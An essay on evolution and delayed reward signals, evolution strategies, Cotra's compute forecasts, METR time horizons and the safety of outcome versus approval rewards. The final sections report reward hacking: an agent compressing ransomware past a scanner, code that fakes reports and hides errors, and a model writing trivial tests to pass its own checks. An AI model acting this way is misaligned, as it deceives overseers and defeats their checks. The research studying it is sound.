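Natural selection acts through an animal's final number of offspring, which comes too late to guide its daily behavior. Animals therefore need internal signals that come much earlier. Hunger drives an animal to eat before it starves, and it learns from pain to avoid injuries that could kill it later. Attachment keeps parents near a child who won't have children for twenty years. In the terms of medical statistics, these signals are surrogates for reproductive success. They can mislead when conditions change, as a taste for sugar does when sugar is plentiful.

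In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) simulated how selection could produce such rewards. They gave a learning agent many reward functions and judged each by how much food the agent ate over its whole life. They used this food total only to choose between reward functions, while the agent learned only from its rewards.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, the agent moved around a six-by-six grid with boxes in two corners. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before it escaped. Each life lasted 20,000 steps, and the boxes contained no food for the first half. The researchers tested 54,000 reward functions over 200 simulated lives each, or about 11 million lives in total.

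The best reward function gave 0.3 or 0.5 for eating, depending on whether one or both boxes were open. It also gave a hungry agent −0.01 for opening a box, compared with −0.05 for doing anything else. The agent therefore played with the boxes during the first 10,000 steps, when this couldn't provide any food. By the time food appeared, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, and it ate more over its life than an agent with the best reward for eating alone. Selection on a late result had produced an early reward for behavior that was useful only later.

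The second experiment put a bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one of them, and whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see a worm only when they were in the same square. It planned its movements using a learned model of the world, but the model was based on the false assumption that the current observation contained everything relevant. The bird therefore kept expecting food where it had found some before.

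| What the bird's reward depended on | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, and doing things it hadn't done recently | 408.7 |

Rewarding only the real objective worked worst, because the bird soon got stuck. The best reward function put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, which sent the bird systematically from corridor to corridor. This result depends on the bird's faulty planning. Singh and colleagues cite an argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do better by caring only about its number of descendants. Rewards for intermediate achievements help agents that lack that understanding.

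The experiments show that selection can find such rewards in very small worlds. Singh and colleagues searched nearly the whole range of reward functions, chose which features the rewards could depend on, and set the boxes' closing rate so that running between them was worthwhile. They didn't simulate mutation or inheritance. So we can't infer from the results how easily natural selection could have found the rewards that people have.

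### Learning within a life

Learning can also make selection more effective, even though offspring don't genetically inherit what their parents learned. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated this with a deliberately extreme problem. Each simulated organism had 20 genes, one for each possible connection in a small neural network. Each gene set its connection correctly, set it incorrectly or left it open to learning. An organism benefited only if all 20 connections were right, so without learning, a partly correct network gave no advantage.

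According to a summary in *Genetic Assimilation and Canalisation in The Baldwin Effect*, by Mills and Watson, the population had 1,000 organisms, each with 1,000 attempts to learn. At the start, a quarter of the genes were right, a quarter were wrong and half were open. On each attempt, an organism filled in its open connections at random. An organism that found the solution at attempt $g$ had a fitness of

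$$w = 1 + 19\left(1 - \frac{g}{1000}\right)$$

One that never found it had a fitness of 1, and one with all the right connections from birth had a fitness of 20.

About three of the first 1,000 organisms would have no wrong genes. Such an organism with 13 open genes has about an 11% chance of finding the solution in its lifetime. With ten open genes the chance is 62%, and with five it is almost certain to succeed, after 32 attempts on average. Learning thus turns an isolated peak into a slope, because each additional right gene makes success more likely or quicker. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a learning attempt can be almost as useful to the evolutionary search as producing a new organism, and it takes much less time. In their simulation, only populations that could learn found the solution, and they found it quickly.

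Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that the original simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, not that the learned solution becomes innate, which is what biologists call the Baldwin effect. They ran the model until every organism had the same genes. All 20 right genes took over in 16.7% of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimated that without learning the chance of this would be about 1 in 11 million.

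They also found that learning can be too easy. An organism with five open genes already has an average fitness of about 19.4, so selection does little to replace those genes with right ones. For a network with 20 connections, the right genes were most likely to take over when organisms had about 250 attempts instead of 1,000. If right genes were common at the start and open ones rare, learning reduced the chance of success.

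Hinton and Nowlan's organisms had to recognize the solution when they found it, which gave them quick and perfectly reliable feedback. Mills and Watson removed this requirement by scoring each organism on the average fitness of 1,024 random variations on its genes, and selection still found the solution much sooner than without the variations. But neither model includes a result that arrives decades after an attempt. Both also rely on a problem with no useful partial solutions, and Hinton and Nowlan concede that the effect is of little interest when evolution can reach a solution through small improvements.

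In all these simulations, the result of a whole life shapes the learner, while the learner relies on much quicker signals. Human planning could have evolved in the same way, without anyone learning from a result that took decades to arrive.

### Evolution strategies

Developers can also train AI by grading whole episodes, without dividing the reward among actions. Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, make random changes to a policy's parameters, run a complete episode with each changed version, and move the parameters towards the changes that did well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used the update

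$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the direction of a random change, $\sigma$ is its size, $F_i$ is the return of the resulting episode, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Since the random changes average zero, the sum divided by $n$ estimates the covariance between a change and the return. It closely resembles the first term of the Price equation.

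Salimans and colleagues argue that evolution strategies suit long episodes. A policy gradient algorithm explores by varying each action separately. Its gradient estimate sums $T$ random terms, one for each action, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to $T$. An evolution strategy makes one set of changes and keeps it for the whole episode, so its estimate has no such sum.

Suppose a single parameter sets the power of a pump at each of 1,000 steps, and the return is the sum of the effects. If the algorithm varies the power separately at each step, the variations mostly cancel out. If it instead varies the parameter once by a similar amount, the effects accumulate, and the return changes by about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 32, times as much. When most of the variation in returns comes from external randomness, varying the parameter needs only about a thousandth as many episodes.

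However, the advantage disappears if each of the 1,000 steps has its own independent parameter. A single return is then used to evaluate 1,000 parameter changes at once, which brings back the noise. With evolution strategies, the noise thus depends on how many separate things the policy has to learn rather than on the number of actions. Salimans and colleagues point out that this can be far fewer than the number of parameters, because many parameters may do much the same job.

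"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" tested the effect of episode length by training policies on the video game Pong at four action frequencies, the highest four times the lowest. Each version took about 100 updates to learn the game. Evolution strategies beat the reinforcement learning algorithm A3C on 23 of 51 Atari games and lost on the other 28. They generally needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C, but about a third as much computation for the same amount of data.

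Evolution strategies are also easy to run in parallel, because processors can recreate each other's random changes and so only have to exchange one return per episode. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with 11 hours on 18.

### Results on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used random changes to train models with billions of parameters, which many researchers had doubted would work, and they needed only 30 changed versions per update. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters solved 60.5% of the puzzles after this training, compared with 32.5% after the better of two GRPO runs and 10.0% before training. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports their explanation that language models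 need to change in only relatively few independent ways to learn a new task.

The size of this advantage is in doubt. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found the two methods within 3 to 4 percentage points of each other and suggested that differences in GRPO software, settings or evaluation might explain the earlier result. It also found that evolution strategies made models lose existing abilities.

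Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that such forgetting is inevitable. They found that models largely kept their other abilities with suitable training settings, and attribute the earlier losses mainly to overfitting. With equal computation, GRPO improved a model's first answers more on average, while evolution strategies made it more likely that at least one of 16 or 32 answers was right. After training on school mathematics, GRPO models did worse than the untrained model by both measures in 15 of 18 comparisons. So evolution strategies seem better at preserving variety in a model's answers, which helps if a computer can check them.

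Making a full set of random changes for every version of a large model takes a lot of computation. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, reduced this with a method named EGGROLL, which builds each change to a large matrix of parameters from two much smaller matrices. This can make training a hundred times faster when there are many versions. After 12 hours of training on 32 graphics processors, a model with 14 billion parameters improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one.

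Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 changed versions of the model per update. The trained model predicted new text slightly better than a conventionally trained one that had seen the same amount of data per update, but training it took about 180 times as many processor-hours. Next-token prediction provides an exact gradient for every token, so replacing those gradients with one score per version discards most of the available information.

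*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) reduces the computation the method needs by testing each random change once, whereas EGGROLL tests both the change and its opposite. In 14 experiments with models of up to 14 billion parameters, the new version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 and significantly worse in none, given the same training time.

The language-model results mostly come from puzzles and math problems that a computer can grade immediately. They show that evolution strategies can compete with reinforcement learning on these tasks, but they barely test the predicted advantage on very long episodes. Evolution strategies also need the final return before each update, so they can't shorten a feedback delay of years.

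## Whether AI needs feedback as slow as evolution's

Natural selection acted on the results of whole lives, while the animals it produced learn from much quicker signals. AI developers might also have to use feedback as slow as evolution's to get a system that learns and plans as well as a person. Cotra (2020) made a detailed case for this possibility in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). She defined TAI roughly as AI that could make the economy grow ten times as fast.

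### Why fast learning might need slow training

Neural networks need far more practice than people do. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play. (A subjective year is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a year.) The language model GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in virtually all language-based jobs. Cotra argued that a transformative model would have to learn much more efficiently, because it would keep running into jobs and research problems that its training data hadn't covered.

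She doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, applies the same simple rule to every data point, and decades of use hadn't made it dramatically more efficient. Meta-learning, in which a slow and simple algorithm trains a model that has its own, faster way of learning, seemed more likely to work. Evolution arguably did the same when it produced animals that can learn tricks their ancestors never needed.

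To find out which of two models picks up new skills slightly faster, a developer has to let both learn something and compare the results. Natural selection made such comparisons about once per generation, and a generation probably lasted several months or years over the relevant period of evolution. Cotra therefore took months or years as her starting guess for the effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model needs, on average, to get one useful data point.

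The length of a generation is rather weak evidence for how long a horizon AI training needs. Natural selection took a whole lifetime to give feedback because it acted only through the number of offspring. A developer, by contrast, can give a model an unfamiliar game and see within hours how well it learns. Testing skills like this takes far less time than a generation, and Cotra herself said that the horizon needed could be much shorter.

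### What a long horizon costs

The horizon matters so much because it multiplies the cost of every data point. Cotra estimated the total computation as

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, usually abbreviated FLOP. $F$ is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, and $H$ is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. The last part, $KP^{\alpha}$, is the number of data points a model with $P$ parameters needs, where $K$ and $\alpha$ are constants estimated from earlier training runs.

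Her worked example is a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person. A person needs hours to get good at an unfamiliar game, so she set $H$ to one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She assumed a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and $10^{11}$ operations per subjective second. With $K = 1700$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, the number of data points is

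$$1700 \times (3 \times 10^9)^{0.8} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{10}$$

That is 65 billion hours of play, or about 7 million years. Multiplying by 3,600 seconds per hour and $10^{11}$ FLOP per second gives $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. (The formula in her report has $10^{11}$ in place of the parameter count, which would give $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, but using 3 billion parameters reproduces her result.) She thought the price explained why nobody had trained such a model yet.

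A transformative model would be much larger. Her central estimates were $10^{16}$ operations per subjective second and about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters. She considered three ranges for the horizon.

| Horizon | Median length | Median training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | $10^{31}$ FLOP |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP |
| Long | 1 year | $10^{38}$ FLOP |

Most of the ten-millionfold difference between the first row and the last comes from the horizon, which is a million times longer. At the 2020 price, even the short-horizon model would have cost $100 trillion. The estimates assume 2020 algorithms, so better ones would lower them, and Cotra also expected computing to get cheaper. But the choice of row would still matter after any plausible fall in prices, and she called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

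### How many lessons have to be long

A model doesn't have to learn everything over the same horizon. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game and strategy over the whole game. The important factor is how quickly the number of data points falls as the horizon gets longer.

In one of Cotra's models, a fraction $q$ of the data points have the shortest horizon, one second. A fraction $q$ of the rest last ten seconds, a fraction $q$ of what then remains last a hundred, and so on. Whatever is left at the end goes to the longest horizon, a billion seconds or about 32 years. The average is

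$$H = \sum_{n=0}^{8} q(1-q)^n\,10^n + (1-q)^9\,10^9$$

With $q = 0.2$, about 13% of the data points last 32 years, and the average is 4.4 years. With $q = 0.8$, only one data point in two million lasts 32 years, and the average falls to 15 minutes, but those rare data points still account for more than half of the total experience. With $q = 0.9$, data points at each level last ten times as long as those at the level before, but there are a tenth as many of them, so every level adds about the same amount of experience and the average is only nine seconds. The average therefore ranges from seconds to years depending on $q$, which nobody knows how to measure.

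Cotra gave a reason to expect that few of the lessons an AI must learn need slow feedback. In her example, a simulated body is hard to control and earns a reward only for walking left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk is complicated, but the body gets feedback on its balance at once. It has to wait 10,000 steps only to learn to go left. If the agent needs a million one-step data points to learn to walk and ten 10,000-step ones to learn the direction, the average horizon is 1.1 steps. She saw something similar in OpenAI Five, which beat people at Dota 2 largely through fast combat, while its strategy was only decent.

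The size of the human genome, about 750 megabytes, also limits how much information natural selection can have stored. If only that much had to come from year-long lessons, her median estimate would be $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP. She was sceptical of this, partly because the same reasoning implies that the video-game learner would cost two or three million dollars, and researchers who could easily afford that hadn't produced one.

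### Subjective years and calendar years

A long horizon in Cotra's sense makes training expensive but needn't make it slow. She imagined models that spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, perhaps in a few hours of real time, before a person grades the result. She also considered a population of agents that compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for subjective years at a time. Such training would only work if the models ran thousands of times faster than people.

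Conversely, an AI that writes "buy this share and hold it for ten years" has used only a few subjective seconds. Cotra counted this among the reasons horizons might be short, since the model needn't run while the consequences play out. The formula therefore adds almost nothing for the ten-year wait. But tailcalled's 2022 argument was about that wait, so even a very short effective horizon wouldn't answer it.

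By her measure, some training episodes are already fairly long. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in 3,000 subjective years, or about three tokens per second. At that rate, a 12,000-token answer to a competition mathematics problem takes about an hour, and an agent's million-token attempt at a software task takes nearly four days. Developers combine such episodes with next-token prediction, where every token is a separate data point, so the training of current models looks like her mixture, in which the overwhelming majority of data points are short.

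### Ways around slow selection

People reached the Moon with brains that natural selection had never tested on space flight, and no engineer had practised on a series of graded Moon missions. This is good evidence that people can succeed at a long project without training on projects of the same length. It is weaker evidence against Cotra, who could reply that the engineers relied on a general ability to learn, which slow selection had produced. The Apollo programme also got plenty of quick feedback from engine tests on the ground and shorter early missions.

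Unlike evolution, a language model can start by learning from the company histories, engineering reports and memoirs in its training text, which describe what people planned and how it turned out, sometimes decades later. The model doesn't have to wait for those outcomes and can learn from the text immediately, one token at a time. Cotra listed imitation of human experts as one way to shorten the horizon. Another was approval from people who can judge which actions will have good results later, as when parents praise a child for doing homework.

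The written record has gaps, though. Founders of successful companies write more memoirs than founders of failed ones, and histories rarely show what would have happened under a plan the company rejected. Training a model to imitate people also does little to make it plan better than they do.

Planning and other reasoning skills learned on short tasks may also transfer to long ones, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues. Cotra's example is arithmetic. A large model trained on sums with one digit, two digits and so on will probably learn the general rule, because that is the most natural way to get them all right, and it can then add numbers of any length. She thought some transfer was likely because people pursue goals more than a generation ahead. But nobody knows whether business strategy has anything as reusable as carrying a digit. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advised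 her on the report, calls the amount of transfer an open question.

The other side can appeal to evolution again. If skill at short tasks grew easily into general long-term planning, such planning should have evolved long ago in small brains that use little energy. Bees and mice can learn new tricks, but neither seems to plan years ahead. This suggests that long-term planning takes something more than skill at short tasks.

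An obvious weakness of the argument is that a worker bee typically lives for weeks and a wild mouse for about a year, so neither could use a ten-year plan, however little energy the necessary brain used. They also can't learn from written accounts of others' plans. Mice may fail to plan far ahead more because they don't need to than because small brains can't learn to.

A model that handles tasks much longer than those it trained on, without much extra training, would be stronger evidence than better performance on short tasks. Both sides expect short-task performance to improve, so that wouldn't settle the question.

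### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of the tasks that it completes half the time. The measure describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the model itself may work much faster. The standard analysis fits a curve of the form

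$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the time horizon and $k$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
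| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The first three figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the last two from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It attributed the pace partly to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, and predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets.

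Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she had raised her prediction to more than 100 hours. The figure for Opus 4.6 had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

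The trend in METR’s time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, an untested bias that could distort the trend as well.

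Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of thirty. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

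Some sceptics predicted that training on gradually longer problems would stop working. They argued that models recombine familiar patterns and can't keep track of many interacting parts of a new problem. The growth in time horizons is evidence against a limit at problems that take an hour or two, but it doesn't rule out one at several months.

### How reliability becomes length

A model can get better at long tasks without learning anything specific to them. Suppose again that a task consists of separate steps and that any mistake ruins it. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the number of steps at which the model has even odds of finishing is

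$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Cutting a model's error rate per step to a tenth lets it complete tasks ten times as long. Developers could achieve that with feedback on single steps alone. Teaching the model to notice and repair its mistakes works equally well, since a model that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors is effectively 99.9% reliable. On this account, steady improvement at short tasks should produce rapidly growing time horizons.

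But the simple model doesn't fit the data very well. It predicts that GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, would have an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes, according to tdo. The simple model also gives GPT-5 a 6% chance on tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, while a METR-style curve through the two measured points gives about 24%. So GPT-5 failed more of the short tasks than constant reliability implies, and probably fewer of the long ones. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, so an AI nearly always completes some and hardly ever completes others.

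Long projects may also be easier to divide than they seem. Cotra points out that teams routinely divide a month's work, although nobody can sensibly divide the debugging of one failing test. A project of several years always has milestones. If this holds generally, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work could carry out projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. This is quite a change of emphasis from her 2020 report, in which she considered that AI might need training over months or years to be able to learn over such periods.

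She doubts that it will fully work. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole in a way that no list of tasks captures, and it might take two months to divide six months of work cleanly enough that they could do without that understanding. Her examples also come from software projects, where the parts have defined connections and a team can test whether they fit together.

### Real work and judgement

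Success rates are lower on the work AI companies give their own agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If task length alone mattered, doubling it should have squared the success rate, taking it from 46% to 21%, but the actual fall was much smaller. The type of task made a larger difference. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Such code is not especially slow to test, so delayed feedback is a poor explanation for the gap. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they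 delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure capability alone.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such figures refute the usual extrapolations. Naam calculates that a forecast based on METR's trend gives the best models in September 2026 an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. When he compared the same models, the ratio was 33. The gap is real, but the 80% threshold makes it look especially large. Agents fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, and a few such failures can reduce an 80% horizon to minutes. The same agents completed almost half of the tasks that take people two to four hours.

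In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models everyday tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of its employees. In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) saw the model make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task, and thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects of several weeks. In a later evaluation, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still considered full automation of AI research unlikely.

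*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models were borderline above METR's bar for evaluation design, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

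One explanation for AI's weak judgement is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Weak judgement needn't come from slow feedback, because an expert can read a proposed evaluation and grade it the same day. The problem may be that experts' time is expensive and they struggle to explain what makes a proposal good. More expert grading could fix AI's weak judgement without anyone waiting years for results.

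Choosing a research direction is closer to the original problem, since it can take years to find out whether the choice was right. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. This division of labour fits the view that AI is weaker where feedback is slow, but a company might also leave such decisions to people to stay in control.

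AI is speeding up research despite these weaknesses. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites evidence from a METR investigation which suggests that progress at Anthropic is already at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. Cotra's 2020 report set a far higher bar for a transformative model, a speed-up of much more than tenfold in research on other transformative technologies, so its estimates for such a model remain untested. But models have become useful in research without anyone training them on feedback that took a generation.

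### Long work with quick results

Nearly all of these tests measure the length of the work. A 12-hour software task can involve thousands of actions, but a computer can test the finished program within minutes, and outside events such as a recession don't affect whether it passes. Time horizons are therefore good evidence that AI can learn to carry out long sequences of actions, but much weaker evidence about decisions whose results take years to appear and depend partly on luck.

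A direct test would have AI systems and people make the same decisions now, such as which research projects to fund, and compare the results ten years later. A quicker version would train a model only on text from before 2010 and have it choose among projects from 2010. This works only if the model's choice wouldn't have changed how the projects turned out.

People get very little slow feedback. A chief executive with a 50-year career could see the full results of at most five ten-year strategies, whereas in the earlier investment example it took about 400 cases to tell good judgement from luck. Whatever skill an experienced executive has at ten-year strategy must therefore come mostly from quicker feedback, other people's experience and general abilities that evolution supplied. A model can already draw on quicker feedback and other people's experience, so the case for a lasting human advantage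 depends on the abilities that came from evolution.

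## The safety of rewarding long-run outcomes or approved steps

A developer training an AI to run an online shop could wait a year and base the reward on the profit in the shop's accounts. Alternatively, the developer could have a manager read each proposed action, such as a price cut or a new supplier, and reward the ones the manager expects to help.

Rewarding an AI for eventual profit reinforces whatever it did before a high profit figure. That could be a pricing strategy no manager would have thought of or a change to the accounting software that inflates the figure, and training would reinforce either one. If the reward is instead a manager's approval of each step, training reinforces only the steps that make sense to the manager. The AI then has little reason to learn the accounting trick, but it also won't learn the pricing strategy unless it can explain why the strategy would work.

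In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the move as an example of what outcome rewards can produce, since no human overseer would have predicted how good it was. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strategy that wins is good even if no one understands it. When the reward only approximates what people want, they may be unable to tell whether a strategy they don't understand is brilliant or has reached a situation that the reward measures badly.

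Reward hacking occurs when a system scores highly in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to earn money by sending ransomware. A basic scanner would probably catch the malicious code. But if developers then train the agent against the scanner while still rewarding profit, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

### Judging over longer spans

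Paul Christiano made a more general version of this argument in 2022, in reply to *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. They argue that AI's main advantage will be in work that people can judge soon after delivery, such as software or a bridge design. They expect people helped by such short-term AI to be able to compete with an AI that has long-term goals.

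They also consider short-term training safer. A next-token predictor could in principle write "blah" over and over, which would be penalized for the first few but would make its later text very predictable. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training scored each token separately on text that people had written.

Christiano's example is an AI that writes code for a business. Its developers judge the code by what happens in the first hour after release, including resource usage and user reports. This rewards good code, but also code that hides errors or fakes the reports. Weeks later, the company talks to its customers and discovers the deception. If the developers label these cases as failures and train on them, the AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody discovers within weeks. In the second case, the developers have created a system that plans weeks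 ahead, although they only wanted an hour's work. The same thing can happen each time they extend the checks.

A toy calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose that of 100 policies training might produce, 90 tamper in ways that come to light within a month, 5 are honest, and 5 tamper only in ways that stay hidden for longer. A monthly check removes the 90 and with them all visible tampering, but half of the remaining policies still tamper. The odds between honesty and well-hidden tampering are still even, as they were before the check. If hidden tampering also raises the measured reward by 10%, and each round of training scales a policy's share in proportion to its reward, the odds rise to nearly 7 to 1 in favour of tampering after 20 rounds.

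Real training doesn't choose from a list of ready-made policies, and nobody knows the starting odds. If honest behaviour is far more common to begin with, the check will mostly leave honest systems. Still, the calculation shows why, once developers have trained against known kinds of tampering, the disappearance of those kinds is weak evidence of honesty. Developers would learn more from a detection method they had never used in training.

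Edelman replied that hiding every trace would be very difficult and that companies would act once tampering hurt their profits. Christiano agreed that they would notice, but he expected many to respond with the quick retraining that worried him. Barak proposed having one AI write code to improve a simple measure such as loading time and another look for bugs, with neither continuing to learn from results after release. Christiano liked this approach but doubted how far it would scale. He compared the human overseers to laypeople refereeing arguments between senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good that day. His wild guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem with roughly the training techniques of the time.

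### How much noise limits long plans

Barak and Edelman's main argument against the superhuman strategist is that the further ahead one looks, the more the outcome depends on unpredictable events and other people's reactions. Beyond some point, even a very sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. An AI chief executive with an elaborate ten-year plan would then have little advantage over a human one, although an AI engineer could be far better than a human engineer.

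As evidence, the essay cites test scores of Swedish men. Chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2. Christiano considered this the weakest part of the essay, since executives also need experience and other abilities that the test doesn't measure. Edelman agreed that it might be.

The argument about noise is stronger, but it mainly counts against plans fixed in advance. Suppose a company's position drifts at random by about one unit a day. After 100 days, a company that never adjusts is typically 10 units off course, while one that corrects the previous day's drift every morning is typically about one unit off. An AI can therefore pursue a distant goal without predicting the path to it. Some steps, such as acquiring money or gaining control over how its performance is measured, are also useful in almost any future.

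People can correct their course too, and they can use short-term AI to do it. So noise supports Barak and Edelman's narrower claim that AI's advantage over people will be smallest in long-range strategy. But it doesn't answer Christiano, because his argument doesn't depend on AI planning better than people over long spans. An AI with mediocre long-range judgement and superhuman programming skills could still use those skills to hide its tampering.

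### Training on approval alone

Google DeepMind's method for avoiding such incentives is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It targets multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps, such as blocking a camera and then cheating in front of it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training judges an action by its own reward and all later ones. MONA uses only the current step:

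$$r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In practice, the developers cut each recorded attempt into single steps and train on each as if it were a complete episode, so a high reward at step two can't reinforce the system's action at step one.

The approval serves as the value function does in other methods, but it comes from the overseer's foresight. The overseer may ask the agent to explain itself or spend months researching the likely consequences, but must not look at what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval, MONA would find the best policy. If the approval reflects how well things would go if an expert took over from the next step, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

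### Three tests

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, which another model graded for correctness. It then wrote a program, which the researchers ran against those tests. They told Gemini 1.5 Flash to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating. When asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on proper tests that the developers had held back. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on those tests.

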